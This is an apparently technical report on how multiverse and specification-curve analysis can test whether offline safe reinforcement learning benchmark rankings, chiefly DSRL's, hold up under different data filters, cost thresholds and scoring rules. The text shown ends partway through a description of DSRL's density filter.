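# Multiverse analysis of how dataset construction choices change safe-learning benchmark rankings

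## What a safe-learning benchmark ranks

Safe learning means learning a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns high reward while keeping a separately measured cost within a limit. A safe-learning benchmark is a collection of tasks, data and scoring rules that researchers use to rank algorithms or trained models. The ranking depends on choices that the benchmark's makers could reasonably have made differently, such as which recorded data to keep, where to set the limit, and how to average the scores. Multiverse analysis repeats the comparison under many reasonable combinations of these choices to find out how much they affect the ranking.

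### Reward, cost and the threshold

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total reward per episode. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number at each step, called the cost, which indicates unsafe events. A trajectory is the record of the states, actions, rewards and costs in one episode.

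*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduces Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that shows why separate numbers for reward and safety are useful. In the simplest kind of task, a robot earns reward for moving towards a marked circle and for reaching it, and then a new circle appears elsewhere. The robot can drive through hazards scattered over the floor, but each step inside one incurs a cost of 1. The paper reports averages over 18 tasks with constraints, scaled so that a standard algorithm that ignores cost has a return of 1 and a constraint violation of 1. Adding an adaptive penalty on cost to the same algorithm cut the violation to 0.026 but also reduced the return to 0.24.

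A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward and keep a single number. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can tell before training which fixed penalty would produce a desired level of safety.

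The usual formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function, and a cost threshold κ completes the problem:

$$\text{maximize } J_R(\pi)\ \text{ over all policies } \pi \text{ for which }\ J_C(\pi)\le\kappa$$

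Here π is a policy, and $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_C(\pi)$ are its expected total reward and cost, which are averages over the trajectories it could produce, weighted by their probabilities. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most κ.

The constraint applies to the average cost across episodes, not to each episode. With κ at 20, a policy that has a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 40 in the other half still counts as safe. Safety Gym supplies the costs but leaves the choice of κ to the system's designer, so a benchmark that labels some policies safe has already made that choice for the designer.

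### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns by trial and error will act unsafely while it learns. Offline safe reinforcement learning avoids this by training on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, with no new interaction. The algorithm therefore learns from the benchmark's data, whereas in many other benchmarks the data are test material, such as questions put to a finished system. Researchers use the simulator again only after training, when they run the policy in it to measure reward and cost.

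The dataset therefore limits what any algorithm can find. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if the recordings contain no examples of high-reward behaviour, it may be impossible to discover that behaviour. Yet a policy must act differently from the recordings to improve on them, and its estimates are least reliable where it does so. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two agents with the same algorithm on identical data, but only one of them acted in the environment to generate that data. The other agent did much worse in every trial. The researchers attribute the gap to extrapolation error, in which the algorithm assigns unrealistic values to actions that the data do not cover and has no new experience to correct them.

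They also proved a result about Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward for each action in each state. With finitely many states and actions, Q-learning run on a fixed batch of data converges to the best values for an environment whose transition probabilities are the frequencies in that batch. This environment generally differs from the real one and depends on the batch, so the same algorithm solves a different problem when the batch changes.

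Results also depend on how cost and reward are related in the dataset. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat two datasets from one environment, at the same cost threshold κ, as different problems. For each dataset, they take the highest reward among trajectories with cost at most κ and subtract the highest reward among those with cost at least κ. If the difference is positive, the most rewarding trajectories are also safe, and simply maximizing reward may be good enough. If it is negative, the highest rewards lie beyond the threshold. They conjecture that a smaller difference makes the problem harder, and say that the comparison is meaningful only within a single task. To test this, they deleted high-reward trajectories that exceeded the threshold and trained ordinary offline algorithms, which ignore cost, on the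 rest. Those algorithms became much safer. A method with no safety mechanism can therefore look safe on one dataset and dangerous on another from the same simulator.

### The seven baselines

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) published DSRL, the main example below, in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The benchmark has 38 tasks and more than 75,000 trajectories, which they recorded from policies trained under varying thresholds and then thinned out. The tasks come from three simulators: Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym; Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has shorter episodes; and MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The benchmark compares seven algorithms.

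Two of them, BC-All and BC-Safe, use only behaviour cloning, which means learning to copy the recorded actions. BC-All trains on every trajectory in the dataset, while BC-Safe trains only on those whose cost is within the threshold. As Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) argued in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, discarding the unsafe data also discards high-reward steps that a better method could have combined with safe ones.

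CDT, the Constrained Decision Transformer, also learns to predict recorded actions, but its input includes targets for the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. A user might initially set these to 80 and 10. After each step, the program subtracts the reward and cost just received, and CDT predicts the next action. One trained CDT can therefore be used with many thresholds, whereas methods that build κ into training must be retrained for each one.

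BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag each add a Lagrange multiplier to an offline algorithm that doesn't account for cost. BCQ learns which actions are likely in the data and chooses among slight variations of them, while BEAR penalizes a policy for deviating from the recorded behaviour. The multiplier, which is the adjustable fine in the car example, is a weight on cost that rises while the estimated cost is above the threshold and falls while it is below.

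CPQ treats actions outside the dataset as unsafe, and when it estimates reward, it leaves out the future value of anything it judges unsafe. COptiDICE estimates how much more or less often the best policy would visit each state-action pair than the dataset does. It then keeps an upper bound on the estimated cost, not just the estimate, under the limit.

The last four all depend on estimating the cost of a policy that has never run. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *COptiDICE* why this is harder than estimating reward. Errors in reward do little harm as long as better actions still rank above worse ones, but the algorithm compares the cost estimate itself with a fixed limit. A slight underestimate therefore yields an unsafe policy, and a slight overestimate yields an overly cautious one. CPQ shows both faults in DSRL. On one button-pressing task it gets the highest reward of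 the seven at more than three times the permitted cost, and on the driving tasks it has almost no cost but negative reward.

### Two scores and one order

DSRL reports two scores for each algorithm on each task:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C_\pi}{\kappa}$$

$R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the average total reward and cost of the trained policy in the simulator, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards recorded for the task. If κ is zero, adding a small constant to the numerator and denominator avoids division by zero. Normalized reward usually lies between 0 and 1 but can fall outside that range, as when BCQ-Lag reaches 1.05 on one running task. A normalized cost of 1 means the policy uses exactly its cost allowance.

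When one algorithm has both more reward and more cost than another, ranking them requires a decision about which matters more. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that several rules are possible and that different situations call for different ones. Their rule places every agent that violates the constraint below every agent that satisfies it. It ranks one safe agent above another only if the first is at least as good on both reward and the cost incurred during training, and better on one of them, so many pairs stay unranked. In their paper on CDT, Liu and colleagues used a rule that ranks all agents by placing safe ones above unsafe ones, then ordering the safe ones by higher reward and the unsafe ones by lower cost. DSRL also puts safety first and highlights the safe agent with the highest reward.

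There is a decent argument for a sharp line because, as Ray and colleagues note, safety requirements generally have a point beyond which lowering the cost further makes a system no safer in any useful sense. It would be odd to keep giving credit past that point. But the line causes difficulty when costs fall close to it. The DSRL scores below are for two tasks with the same simple robot. PointGoal1 is the task with a goal and hazards, and in PointCircle2 the robot earns reward for circling but must stay inside a boundary. The ranks come from applying the complete rule to the published averages.

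| Algorithm | PointGoal1 reward | PointGoal1 cost | Rank | PointCircle2 reward | PointCircle2 cost | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.65 | 0.95 | 2 | 0.66 | 4.17 | 5 |
| BC-Safe | 0.43 | 0.54 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.99 | 1 |
| CDT | 0.69 | 1.12 | 5 | 0.64 | 1.05 | 2 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.66 | 2.60 | 3 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.74 | 1.18 | 6 | 0.63 | 4.27 | 6 |
| CPQ | 0.57 | 0.35 | 3 | 0.24 | 3.58 | 4 |
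| COptiDICE | 0.49 | 1.66 | 7 | 0.85 | 8.61 | 7 |

On PointGoal1, BEAR-Lag earns the most reward but ranks sixth. BCQ-Lag ranks first with a cost of 0.98. Adding 0.03 to that cost would drop it to fourth, behind BC-All, CPQ and BC-Safe, while subtracting 0.03 from its reward would leave it first. At a threshold of 20, a difference of 0.03 is 0.6 units of cost, which is less than one step inside a hazard in an episode of 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.46 for BCQ-Lag's cost. That figure combines variation across episodes, random seeds and three thresholds, so it is not the standard error of the mean, but with only three seeds I would not rely on the second decimal place.

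On PointCircle2, BC-Safe is the only safe algorithm, with a normalized cost of 0.99. CDT earns a third more reward but exceeds the limit of 1 by 0.05, which is one unit of cost per episode at a threshold of 20. CDT's averages also narrowly exceed the limit, at 1.06 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 1.04 on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, so the rule ranks it below BC-Safe on both, even though BC-Safe earns clearly less reward. Other results are far from the limit. No algorithm gets below 2.5 on CarCircle2, and CDT earns nearly full reward at a cost of 0.01 on HalfCheetahVelocity, so a small change in cost would not change the winner on either task.

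Later papers that use DSRL have changed its cost limits or the way it reports cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) sets the cost limit κ at 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two simulators, whereas DSRL averaged results over limits of 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the others. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports raw reward and cost on fifteen of the tasks, with limits of 20 and 25. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) lists DSRL's metrics as the ones it uses, but its printed formula normalizes cost between a minimum and a maximum, so a score of 1 no longer marks the threshold. Each paper's results can still identify a best method, but it is unclear which of these rankings would hold under other reasonable choices.

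## How multiverse and specification-curve analysis work

Psychologists ran into the same problem with experiments. After collecting people's answers, a researcher decides which participants to exclude, how to score the answers and which statistical model to fit. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn called this flexibility "researcher degrees of freedom" in 2011. Multiverse analysis and specification-curve analysis report the results of many reasonable sets of decisions instead of one. Their inventors were studying single effects, such as a difference between two groups. A benchmark produces a ranking, so the methods need some adjustment.

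### Forking paths

A researcher testing for an effect usually reports a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the effect does not exist. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. Twenty tests of nonexistent effects should therefore produce about one significant result on average, and statisticians have long corrected for the number of tests.

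In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) pointed out that a researcher who runs only one test can have the same problem. Suppose she looks at her data, notices two odd participants, drops them and runs her test. With different data she might have dropped nobody, or split the sample by age, and run a different test. Her p-value doesn't account for those other tests. This can happen without any dishonesty, and even without her realizing that she had a choice. Benchmark makers are in a similar position if they plot their recorded trajectories, decide that one region looks too crowded and then pick a rule for thinning it out.

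### A multiverse of datasets

Steegen et al. (2016) observe that researchers partly construct the data they analyse. Each reasonable combination of processing steps turns the same raw records into a different dataset. Steegen et al. call the full set of these datasets a multiverse, and a multiverse analysis runs the same statistical test on every dataset in it.

Their example comes from two published studies, of 275 and 502 women, on whether fertility affects religious and political attitudes. The original researchers reported that single women were less religious at the fertile time of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. Steegen et al. obtained the raw data and listed five decisions behind this result:

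- which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility (five options)
- how to estimate the start of the next period (two options in the first study, three in the second)
- who counts as single (three options)
- whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which measure (three options)
- whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two options)

Where they could, they took the alternatives from papers by the same research group, which makes them hard to dismiss as unreasonable. The first study allows 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty of these are inconsistent because they use one measure of cycle length to exclude women and another to estimate when the next period starts. Removing them leaves 120 datasets. Removing inconsistent combinations from the second study leaves 210.

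| Outcome | Published p-value | Datasets | Share with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first study | 0.012 | 120 | 6% |
| Religiosity, second study | 0.004 | 210 | 42% |
| Fiscal attitudes | Not significant | 210 | 8% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 210 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 210 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 210 | 57% |

The first result looks very weak, since only 7 of the 120 datasets reproduce it. For most of the other results, the conclusion depends on which options a reader finds convincing. The grid of p-values also shows which choices cause the disagreement. One answer to the relationship question, "dating or involved with only one partner", could describe either a single woman or a committed one. The effect on social attitudes was almost always significant when these women counted as single, and not significant when they counted as committed.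 By contrast, the rules for excluding participants made little difference to the religiosity result in the second study.

Steegen et al. recommend using such findings to "deflate" the multiverse. A clearer question about relationships would have removed that decision and cut the number of datasets to 40 and 70. Similarly, in safe learning, if the people who will use a robot can say how many collisions they would accept, nobody has to choose a threshold arbitrarily. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to their decisions before seeing the data, prevents the data from influencing those decisions but does not deflate the multiverse. The result still comes from one combination of decisions and may not hold under the others.

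This multiverse varies only the data and keeps the statistical test fixed. Steegen et al. suggest crossing it with a second multiverse of statistical models. In a safe-learning benchmark, the filter and data mixture are decisions about data, while the scoring threshold and averaging method are decisions about analysis. In this report, a specification includes both kinds of decisions.

It is hard to say whether 42% is a lot, because the 210 datasets come from the same women, so a chance result in one tends to appear in the others. Steegen et al. state that their analysis sets no threshold for calling an effect robust.

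### The specification curve

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) choose the reasonable specifications, plot their results, and add a test of all the results together.

A reasonable specification must be consistent with the theory under test, be statistically valid, and not duplicate another one. For example, log(x + 1) and log(x + 1.1) are both valid transformations, but including both would count one choice twice. If the full set is too large to run, a random sample of a few thousand specifications is enough. Experts will disagree about what belongs in the set. The method does not settle such disagreements, but it lets experts find out whether they disagree about which analyses are valid or have only reported different ones from the same set.

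Simonsohn and colleagues applied specification-curve analysis to a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because the names sound less threatening and people take fewer precautions. The journal that published the claim had also published four critical letters proposing other analyses. Simonsohn and colleagues built 1,728 specifications by varying which storms to drop as outliers, how to measure femininity, which other variables to include, which regression to use and how femininity should enter it.

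The plot has two panels. The upper panel shows the estimates from smallest to largest, here from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Under each estimate, marks in the lower panel show the choices that produced it, so a reader can see whether the high or low estimates share a choice. For instance, negative estimates came only from an unusual combination of choices that included leaving out the year. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 had the predicted sign, but only 37 were significant.

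The joint test compares this curve with curves from data in which the effect is absent. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between name and deaths but leaves everything else about the storms intact. They did this 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications on each shuffled dataset. At least 37 specifications were significant in 425 of the datasets, so the p-value is 425/500 = 0.85, and the 37 significant results in the original data are no more than chance would produce.

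When specifications share their data, agreement among them on an effect's direction is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost 99% of the hurricane estimates had the predicted sign, but the p-value for that share was 0.156, because shuffled data also tend to give estimates that mostly share a sign. The size of the effect can be more informative. In a field experiment, employers received made-up résumés with randomly assigned names, and applicants with distinctively Black names got fewer calls back. This effect is probably real, and all 90 specifications agreed on its direction, yet the p-value for that agreement was 0.125. The median effect, a callback rate 3.1 percentage points lower, had a p-value below 0.002. HBS RCS's *Specification Curve Analysis* explains that the 2020 version of the method replaces the share of signs with the average Z-value, which is roughly an estimate divided by its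 standard error.

A joint test of this kind can also work when the individual tests are faulty. *Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) describes a simulation in which five regressions violated an assumption, and each detected a nonexistent effect more than 40% of the time. The joint test, which used resampled data, did so about 5% of the time.

Shuffling assumes exchangeability, meaning that if there is no effect, any hurricane could equally well have had any of the names. The hurricane data may not fully satisfy this assumption. Simonsohn and colleagues note that all storms before 1979 had names of one gender, so a storm from 1960 could not have received some of the names on the list. Shuffling separately within each period would avoid this problem, and a test for benchmarks needs a similar restriction.

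### Measuring the stability of a ranking

A multiverse of benchmark specifications needs measures of how much the order of the algorithms changes. Kendall's τ compares two orders by looking at every pair of items. A pair is concordant if both orders place the same item higher, and discordant if they disagree. For n items without ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. Identical orders give 1, and reversed orders give −1. The table below shows four invented specifications that rank algorithms A, B, C and D. Four algorithms make six pairs, so each discordant pair lowers τ by a third.

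| Specification | Order, best first | Discordant pairs | τ with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A, B, C, D | None | 1 |
| Different filter | B, A, C, D | A and B | 0.67 |
| Different mixture | A, B, D, C | C and D | 0.67 |
| Different threshold | B, C, A, D | A and B, A and C | 0.33 |

Changing the filter and changing the mixture give the same τ, but only the filter changes the winner. Someone choosing an algorithm to deploy would care about that, and so τ needs a companion measure. The winner share of an algorithm is the fraction of specifications in which it comes first, with ties split equally:

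$$W_a=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathbf{1}[\text{algorithm } a \text{ ranks first in specification } s]$$

S is the number of specifications, and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. In the example, A and B each have a winner share of 50%. A winner share depends on which specifications the multiverse includes. Adding ten more filters that favour B would raise B's share even if the results under the existing specifications stayed the same. The share therefore describes the chosen set of specifications, not the probability that B is best.

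The pairwise reversal rate is the fraction of alternative specifications that rank two algorithms in the opposite order from the baseline. In the example, it is 2/3 for A and B, 1/3 for A and C, 1/3 for C and D, and zero for the other three pairs. The average over all six pairs is 0.22. When there are no ties, this average always equals (1 − τ̄)/2, where τ̄ is the mean τ between the baseline and the alternatives, here 0.56. The individual rates also show which comparisons are fragile, which τ̄ does not. If a benchmark has no natural baseline, one can compare every specification with every other and report how often each pair of algorithms changes order.

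A variant called τ-b handles ties by replacing the denominator with the square root of the product of two counts, the number of pairs not tied in one order and the number not tied in the other. Rules like the one in Safety Gym leave many pairs of safe agents unranked. These pairs are not ties, and it seems better to report how many of them a specification produces than to include them in τ.

### Variance components

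The measures above use only ranks. Variance components use the scores themselves, and they separate differences between algorithms from differences that specifications and random seeds cause. For one task, a simple model of the score of algorithm a under specification s with seed r is

$$y_{asr}=\mu+\alpha_a+\beta_s+(\alpha\beta)_{as}+\varepsilon_{asr}$$

Here μ is the overall average, $\alpha_a$ is how much better or worse algorithm a is than average, and $\beta_s$ is how much specification s raises or lowers every algorithm's reward alike. The interaction $(\alpha\beta)_{as}$ is the additional effect of specification s on algorithm a in particular, and ε is variation between seeds. Each term has a variance across the multiverse. A specification that raises every reward by 0.2 changes the scores but not their order, so only the interaction and the seeds can reorder the algorithms on reward.

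The generalizability coefficient, which comes from educational testing, summarizes how well the observed differences reflect stable ones:

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_A}{\sigma^2_A+\sigma^2_{AS}/n_S+\sigma^2_E/(n_S n_R)}$$

The variances are for the algorithms (A), the interaction (AS) and the seeds (E), while $n_S$ is the number of specifications and $n_R$ is the number of seeds per specification. A value near 1 means that another sample of specifications and seeds would probably give similar differences between the algorithms. Suppose the variances are 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. One specification with three seeds gives 0.04/(0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 0.50. Using 30 seeds raises the coefficient only to 0.56, and adding more seeds can't raise it beyond about 0.57. Four specifications with three seeds each give 0.80, with less than half the training runs of the 30-seed design.

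An analyst can split the specification term into separate interactions between algorithm and each of filter, mixture, and threshold. The decision with the largest interaction reorders the algorithms most. The coefficient treats the specifications as a random sample of all reasonable ones, which is a strong assumption when someone picked three filters by hand.

In safe learning, even a change that affects every algorithm equally can reorder a ranking that places safe agents above unsafe ones, because the ranking compares each cost with a fixed limit. For example, BCQ-Lag would lose its narrow first place on PointGoal1 if every algorithm's cost rose slightly. For costs, an analyst should therefore also use the stricter version of the coefficient, which adds $\sigma^2_S/n_S$, the variance of the shared specification term, to the denominator. Neither version captures the jump in rank when a cost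 crosses the limit, so rank measures are still necessary.

### A joint test for rankings

These measures don't show whether an algorithm that consistently ranks first is better or just lucky. If every specification uses the same few training seeds, one lucky run can put an algorithm first in all of them. A permutation test can check for this. The version below adapts the shuffling test that Simonsohn and colleagues designed for effects rather than rankings.

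The null hypothesis is that the algorithms are interchangeable, meaning that on any given task, their runs all come from the same distribution and their names are arbitrary labels.

1. Train every algorithm under every specification, using the same tasks and seeds throughout, and keep the separate result of each run.
2. For each task and seed, shuffle the algorithm names. Apply the same shuffle to all specifications, so that an algorithm's whole row of results moves together.
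3. Average the scores and rank the algorithms again under every specification, exactly as in the real analysis.
4. Record a summary, such as the winner share of the algorithm that the benchmark favours or its median lead over the runner-up.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and count how often the shuffled summary is as large as the real one.

Shuffling within a task matters because tasks differ in difficulty, just as storms from different periods had different possible names. Whole rows need to move together because specifications share data and seeds. Shuffling each specification separately would make them look independent, so ordinary agreement between them would seem remarkable. Simonsohn and colleagues used 500 repetitions, but *Inference with specification curve analysis*, published on R-universe by the developers of the R package specr, suggests 1,000 or preferably 10,000.

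A single algorithm that fails everywhere can be enough to reject the hypothesis that all seven are interchangeable, depending on the summary. To support the claim that one algorithm beats another, the test should swap only those two names. On a single task with three seeds, there are 2³ = 8 ways to do this, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/8, and no result could be significant. Using all 38 DSRL tasks with three seeds each would give 114 separate swaps. These tests need the result of each run, so published averages are not enough. The résumé example also suggests using the median lead rather than the winner share, because the share ignores how large the lead is.

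### A benchmark that reordered its methods

The closest precedent in machine learning is *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* by Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), who varied the design of a benchmark and counted the resulting ranks. They reused the results of an earlier study that compared, on 18 datasets, 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. They considered nine selections of datasets (all 18, or subsets of 8 to 10 with, say, many or few patients), two performance measures, four ways to fill in missing results and four ways to combine results across datasets, which makes 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings.

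Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others came second at least once. The remaining method, a reference that ignores all information about individual patients, ranked as high as third. Ten methods came last, or tied for last, at least once. These extremes somewhat exaggerate how much the rankings varied, because the ranks were far from evenly spread. For example, a method that uses only clinical information, with no genetic data, came first or second in about half of the rankings.

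Because honest researchers would not search all 288 combinations for a flattering result, Nießl and colleagues also simulated a milder process. They started from the original design and picked the best option for a chosen method one decision at a time: first how to treat missing results, then how to combine datasets, then the performance measure, and finally the datasets. Of the 13 methods, eight reached their best rank across all 288 combinations, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 needed at most two changes. A researcher who adjusts one or two details after seeing disappointing results could therefore do nearly as well as one who searches every combination.

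They used multidimensional unfolding to see which decisions mattered. This technique plots rankings and methods as points on a flat map, with each ranking close to the methods at its top. When they changed one decision and kept the rest fixed, the performance measure and the choice of datasets usually moved a ranking furthest, and the treatment of missing results moved it least. The effect of the other decisions also depended on the performance measure. They made less difference under the C-index, which measures only whether a method puts patients in the right order of risk, than under the integrated Brier score, which also measures how accurate the predicted probabilities are. In a further analysis of 774 rankings from randomly chosen groups of datasets, smaller groups gave more variable rankings.

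Nießl and colleagues caution that many of the 13 methods performed almost equally well, which makes ranks easy to change, and that their numbers do not carry over to other benchmarks. Their study needed no new training because it selected among finished datasets and rescored existing results. In a multiverse for offline safe learning, however, each new filter or mixture means training every algorithm again. Seven algorithms on 38 tasks with three seeds require 798 training runs for each version of the data, even without varying the threshold.

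### Sampling a multiverse that is too large to run

*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to run fewer specifications. The method runs a small, well-spread sample and fits a Gaussian process to the results, which is a statistical model that predicts the outcome at untried points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then runs the batch of specifications expected to reduce the total uncertainty most, and repeats the cycle. The procedure aims to learn how the outcome varies across all the specifications, whereas ordinary tuning looks for the best setting and samples heavily around it.

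They first applied it to a dispute about optimizers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's weights during training. One group had reported that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum beats the popular optimizer Adam. Two replications on an image-recognition task found that the advantage disappears if one also tunes ε, a small constant in Adam that most people leave at its default value. Bell and colleagues trained the same type of network on the same task, varying ε and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and planned three batches of 32 points. SGD did better over a wide middle range of learning rates. Adam did better at rates below about 0.001 and at very high rates, though the model's estimates were less certain at the very high ones. The learning rate alone accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference between the optimizers, and ε for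 almost none.

Here the ranking reverses when a single choice changes. But the comparison gives both optimizers the same learning rate at each point, while in practice people tune each one separately. Bell and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimizer may hardly matter once the learning rate is suitable. The result therefore shows how strongly an untuned comparison depends on the shared learning rate, but it is weaker evidence about which optimizer to use.

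Their other study concerned batch size, the number of examples a network processes before each update to its weights. Many researchers had found that networks trained with large batches perform worse on new data, and others had found that a higher learning rate fixes this. Bell and colleagues varied both settings across three network designs and three image datasets. On two of the datasets, accuracy stayed high as long as batch size and learning rate rose together. This would explain why studies that varied only one disagreed.

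The statistical support is modest, however. The evidence favoured a model in which the two settings interact over one in which they act separately, but by less than two to one. Leaving out the third dataset, on which no network learned anything useful, raised the ratio to about three to one.

A surrogate model of this kind could suit safe-learning benchmarks, where the threshold and the strength of a filter can take any value in a range. But ranks jump when an algorithm's cost crosses the limit, and a standard Gaussian process models smooth changes. Modeling each algorithm's reward and cost, then calculating the ranks from those predictions, would probably work better.

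### Specifications that fail

The large-batch study had 224 trials. Nine did not converge, and Bell and colleagues excluded another 115 because the networks had not reached 99% accuracy on their training data. That accuracy rule alone removed more than half of the multiverse, and other researchers might have set the threshold at 95%. A multiverse tends to include combinations that a researcher would normally abandon without mention, and how to handle these failures is one more decision that can affect the result.

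In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) made failures a central part of a multiverse with 960 combinations of choices. They re-examined a study of German politicians' speeches, social media posts and interviews. The original researchers had used a language model to label sentences that express communion, meaning warmth and concern for others, and found more of them among politicians from left-leaning parties. Linde and colleagues labelled sentences with four language models, three smaller fine-tuned networks and several versions of an older technique, the support vector machine. They also varied the instructions to the language models, the composition of the training data, the sample of sentences and the final statistical model.

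Most estimates were in the same direction as the original finding. The labelling method caused much of the variation, and the language models Gemma3 and LLaMA3 gave consistently lower estimates than the others. When the analysis drew the same number of sentences from each party instead of sampling at random, most estimates in one of the two final models were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Balancing the training data between categories, the closest choice here to a data mixture, made relatively little difference. The multiverse does not include the original analysis, because Linde and colleagues considered commercially hosted models impossible to reproduce and excluded them, including the one the original study used.

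Failures were common. One of the fine-tuned networks failed completely in 36 cases because of unsuitable training settings. The language model Teuken left more than half of the sentences unlabelled in every specification, often because its answers did not follow the required format. Failure rates also differed between the parties the study was comparing, so dropping the unlabelled sentences could bias the estimate as well as make it less precise. In another of their examples, with 144 combinations, some models got stuck during fitting, so the researchers ran each combination ten times. Every combination succeeded at least five times, which suggests that those failures were partly due to chance and not to impossible specifications.

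In a ranking, a missing result also affects the positions of the other methods. Nießl and colleagues compared four rules for replacing missing results. The first used the average of the successful runs, and the second used the score expected from random guessing. The third used the average if fewer than a fifth of the runs had failed and the random score otherwise. The fourth combined the two scores, weighted by the share of runs that failed. Random guessing is a natural floor for survival prediction, but offline safe learning has no equally obvious one, because a policy that barely moves may have a cost of zero, count as safe and rank above every algorithm that earned a high reward but slightly exceeded the cost limit.

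## Listing the choices that make a dataset

A multiverse analysis requires a list of choices to vary, which benchmark papers seldom provide. For DSRL, a reader can assemble most of the list by following the data from the first training run to the downloaded file. The paper describes the main steps, and FSRL, the package the same team wrote to train safe policies and record their behaviour, shows how some of those steps work. A few settings appear in neither the paper nor FSRL.

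### Training the policies that generate the data

DSRL's 38 datasets range from 651 trajectories for CarRun to 5,728 for AntCircle, both in Bullet-Safety-Gym. The overview table lists 14,498 trajectories for Bullet-Safety-Gym, but the counts for its eight tasks sum to 15,384. The difference of 886 is exactly the size of the BallCircle dataset, which the overview seems to leave out. The full collection therefore probably has 76,093 trajectories, not 75,207, though "over 75,000" is correct either way.

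For the 29 robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained policies in the simulator and recorded their episodes. FSRL offers seven training algorithms. Four add a Lagrange multiplier to a standard algorithm (PPO, TRPO, DDPG or SAC), while CPO, FOCOPS and CVPO handle the cost limit in other ways. According to the paper, the researchers varied the algorithm, the training settings and the cost threshold, then merged the results. The paper does not state how many trajectories came from each algorithm, and the downloaded files do not include this information either. According to DSRL's README, each dataset has seven arrays (the observations before and after each step, the actions, rewards and costs, and two markers for the end of an episode), none of which identifies the policy that produced a trajectory.

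Other mixtures would be reasonable. *Offline Algorithms*, in the documentation for OmniSafe, another safe-learning library, gives an example in which just two agents are trained to generate data. One uses PPO, which ignores cost, and the other uses PPO with a Lagrange multiplier.

In DSRL, the cost threshold gradually rises or falls during training. A policy trained at a single threshold would tend to produce trajectories with costs close to it, so moving the threshold spreads the trajectories over a wider range of costs. The paper doesn't report the range of these training thresholds or how quickly they change.

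Liu and colleagues also kept exploration noise high. A stochastic policy draws each action from a bell curve, which usually narrows as the policy improves during training. They kept the curve's standard deviation at or above e⁻², or about 0.14, because a policy that settles too early may fail to adapt when the threshold moves. This minimum is one of the few settings the paper states as a number. It does not cover DDPG, whose policies are deterministic and need a separate source of noise.

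FSRL's documentation says the recording buffer stores trajectories "collected during training". A dataset can therefore include poor episodes from partly trained policies, even though the paper calls the policies experts. Neither the paper nor the documentation says when in training recording began.

### How the density filter works

Liu and colleagues applied a density filter twice. The first pass ran during collection, to stop the recordings from filling the computer's memory. The second ran after they had merged the data from different training runs, to remove trajectories from crowded regions of the plot of total cost against total reward. The paper gives no settings for either pass, but FSRL's source code shows how the filter works during collection:

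1. The buffer stores each finished trajectory until the count reaches a trigger, which by default is twice the number to keep.
2. The filter lays a grid over the plot, from the lowest to the highest recorded value on each axis. The number of divisions on each axis is the square root of the number of trajectories to keep, rounded up.
3. It keeps one trajectory from each occupied cell, always the one stored most recently.
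4. If that leaves too few, it picks a cell at random from those with trajectories left, keeps the newest one there, and repeats until it reaches the target.

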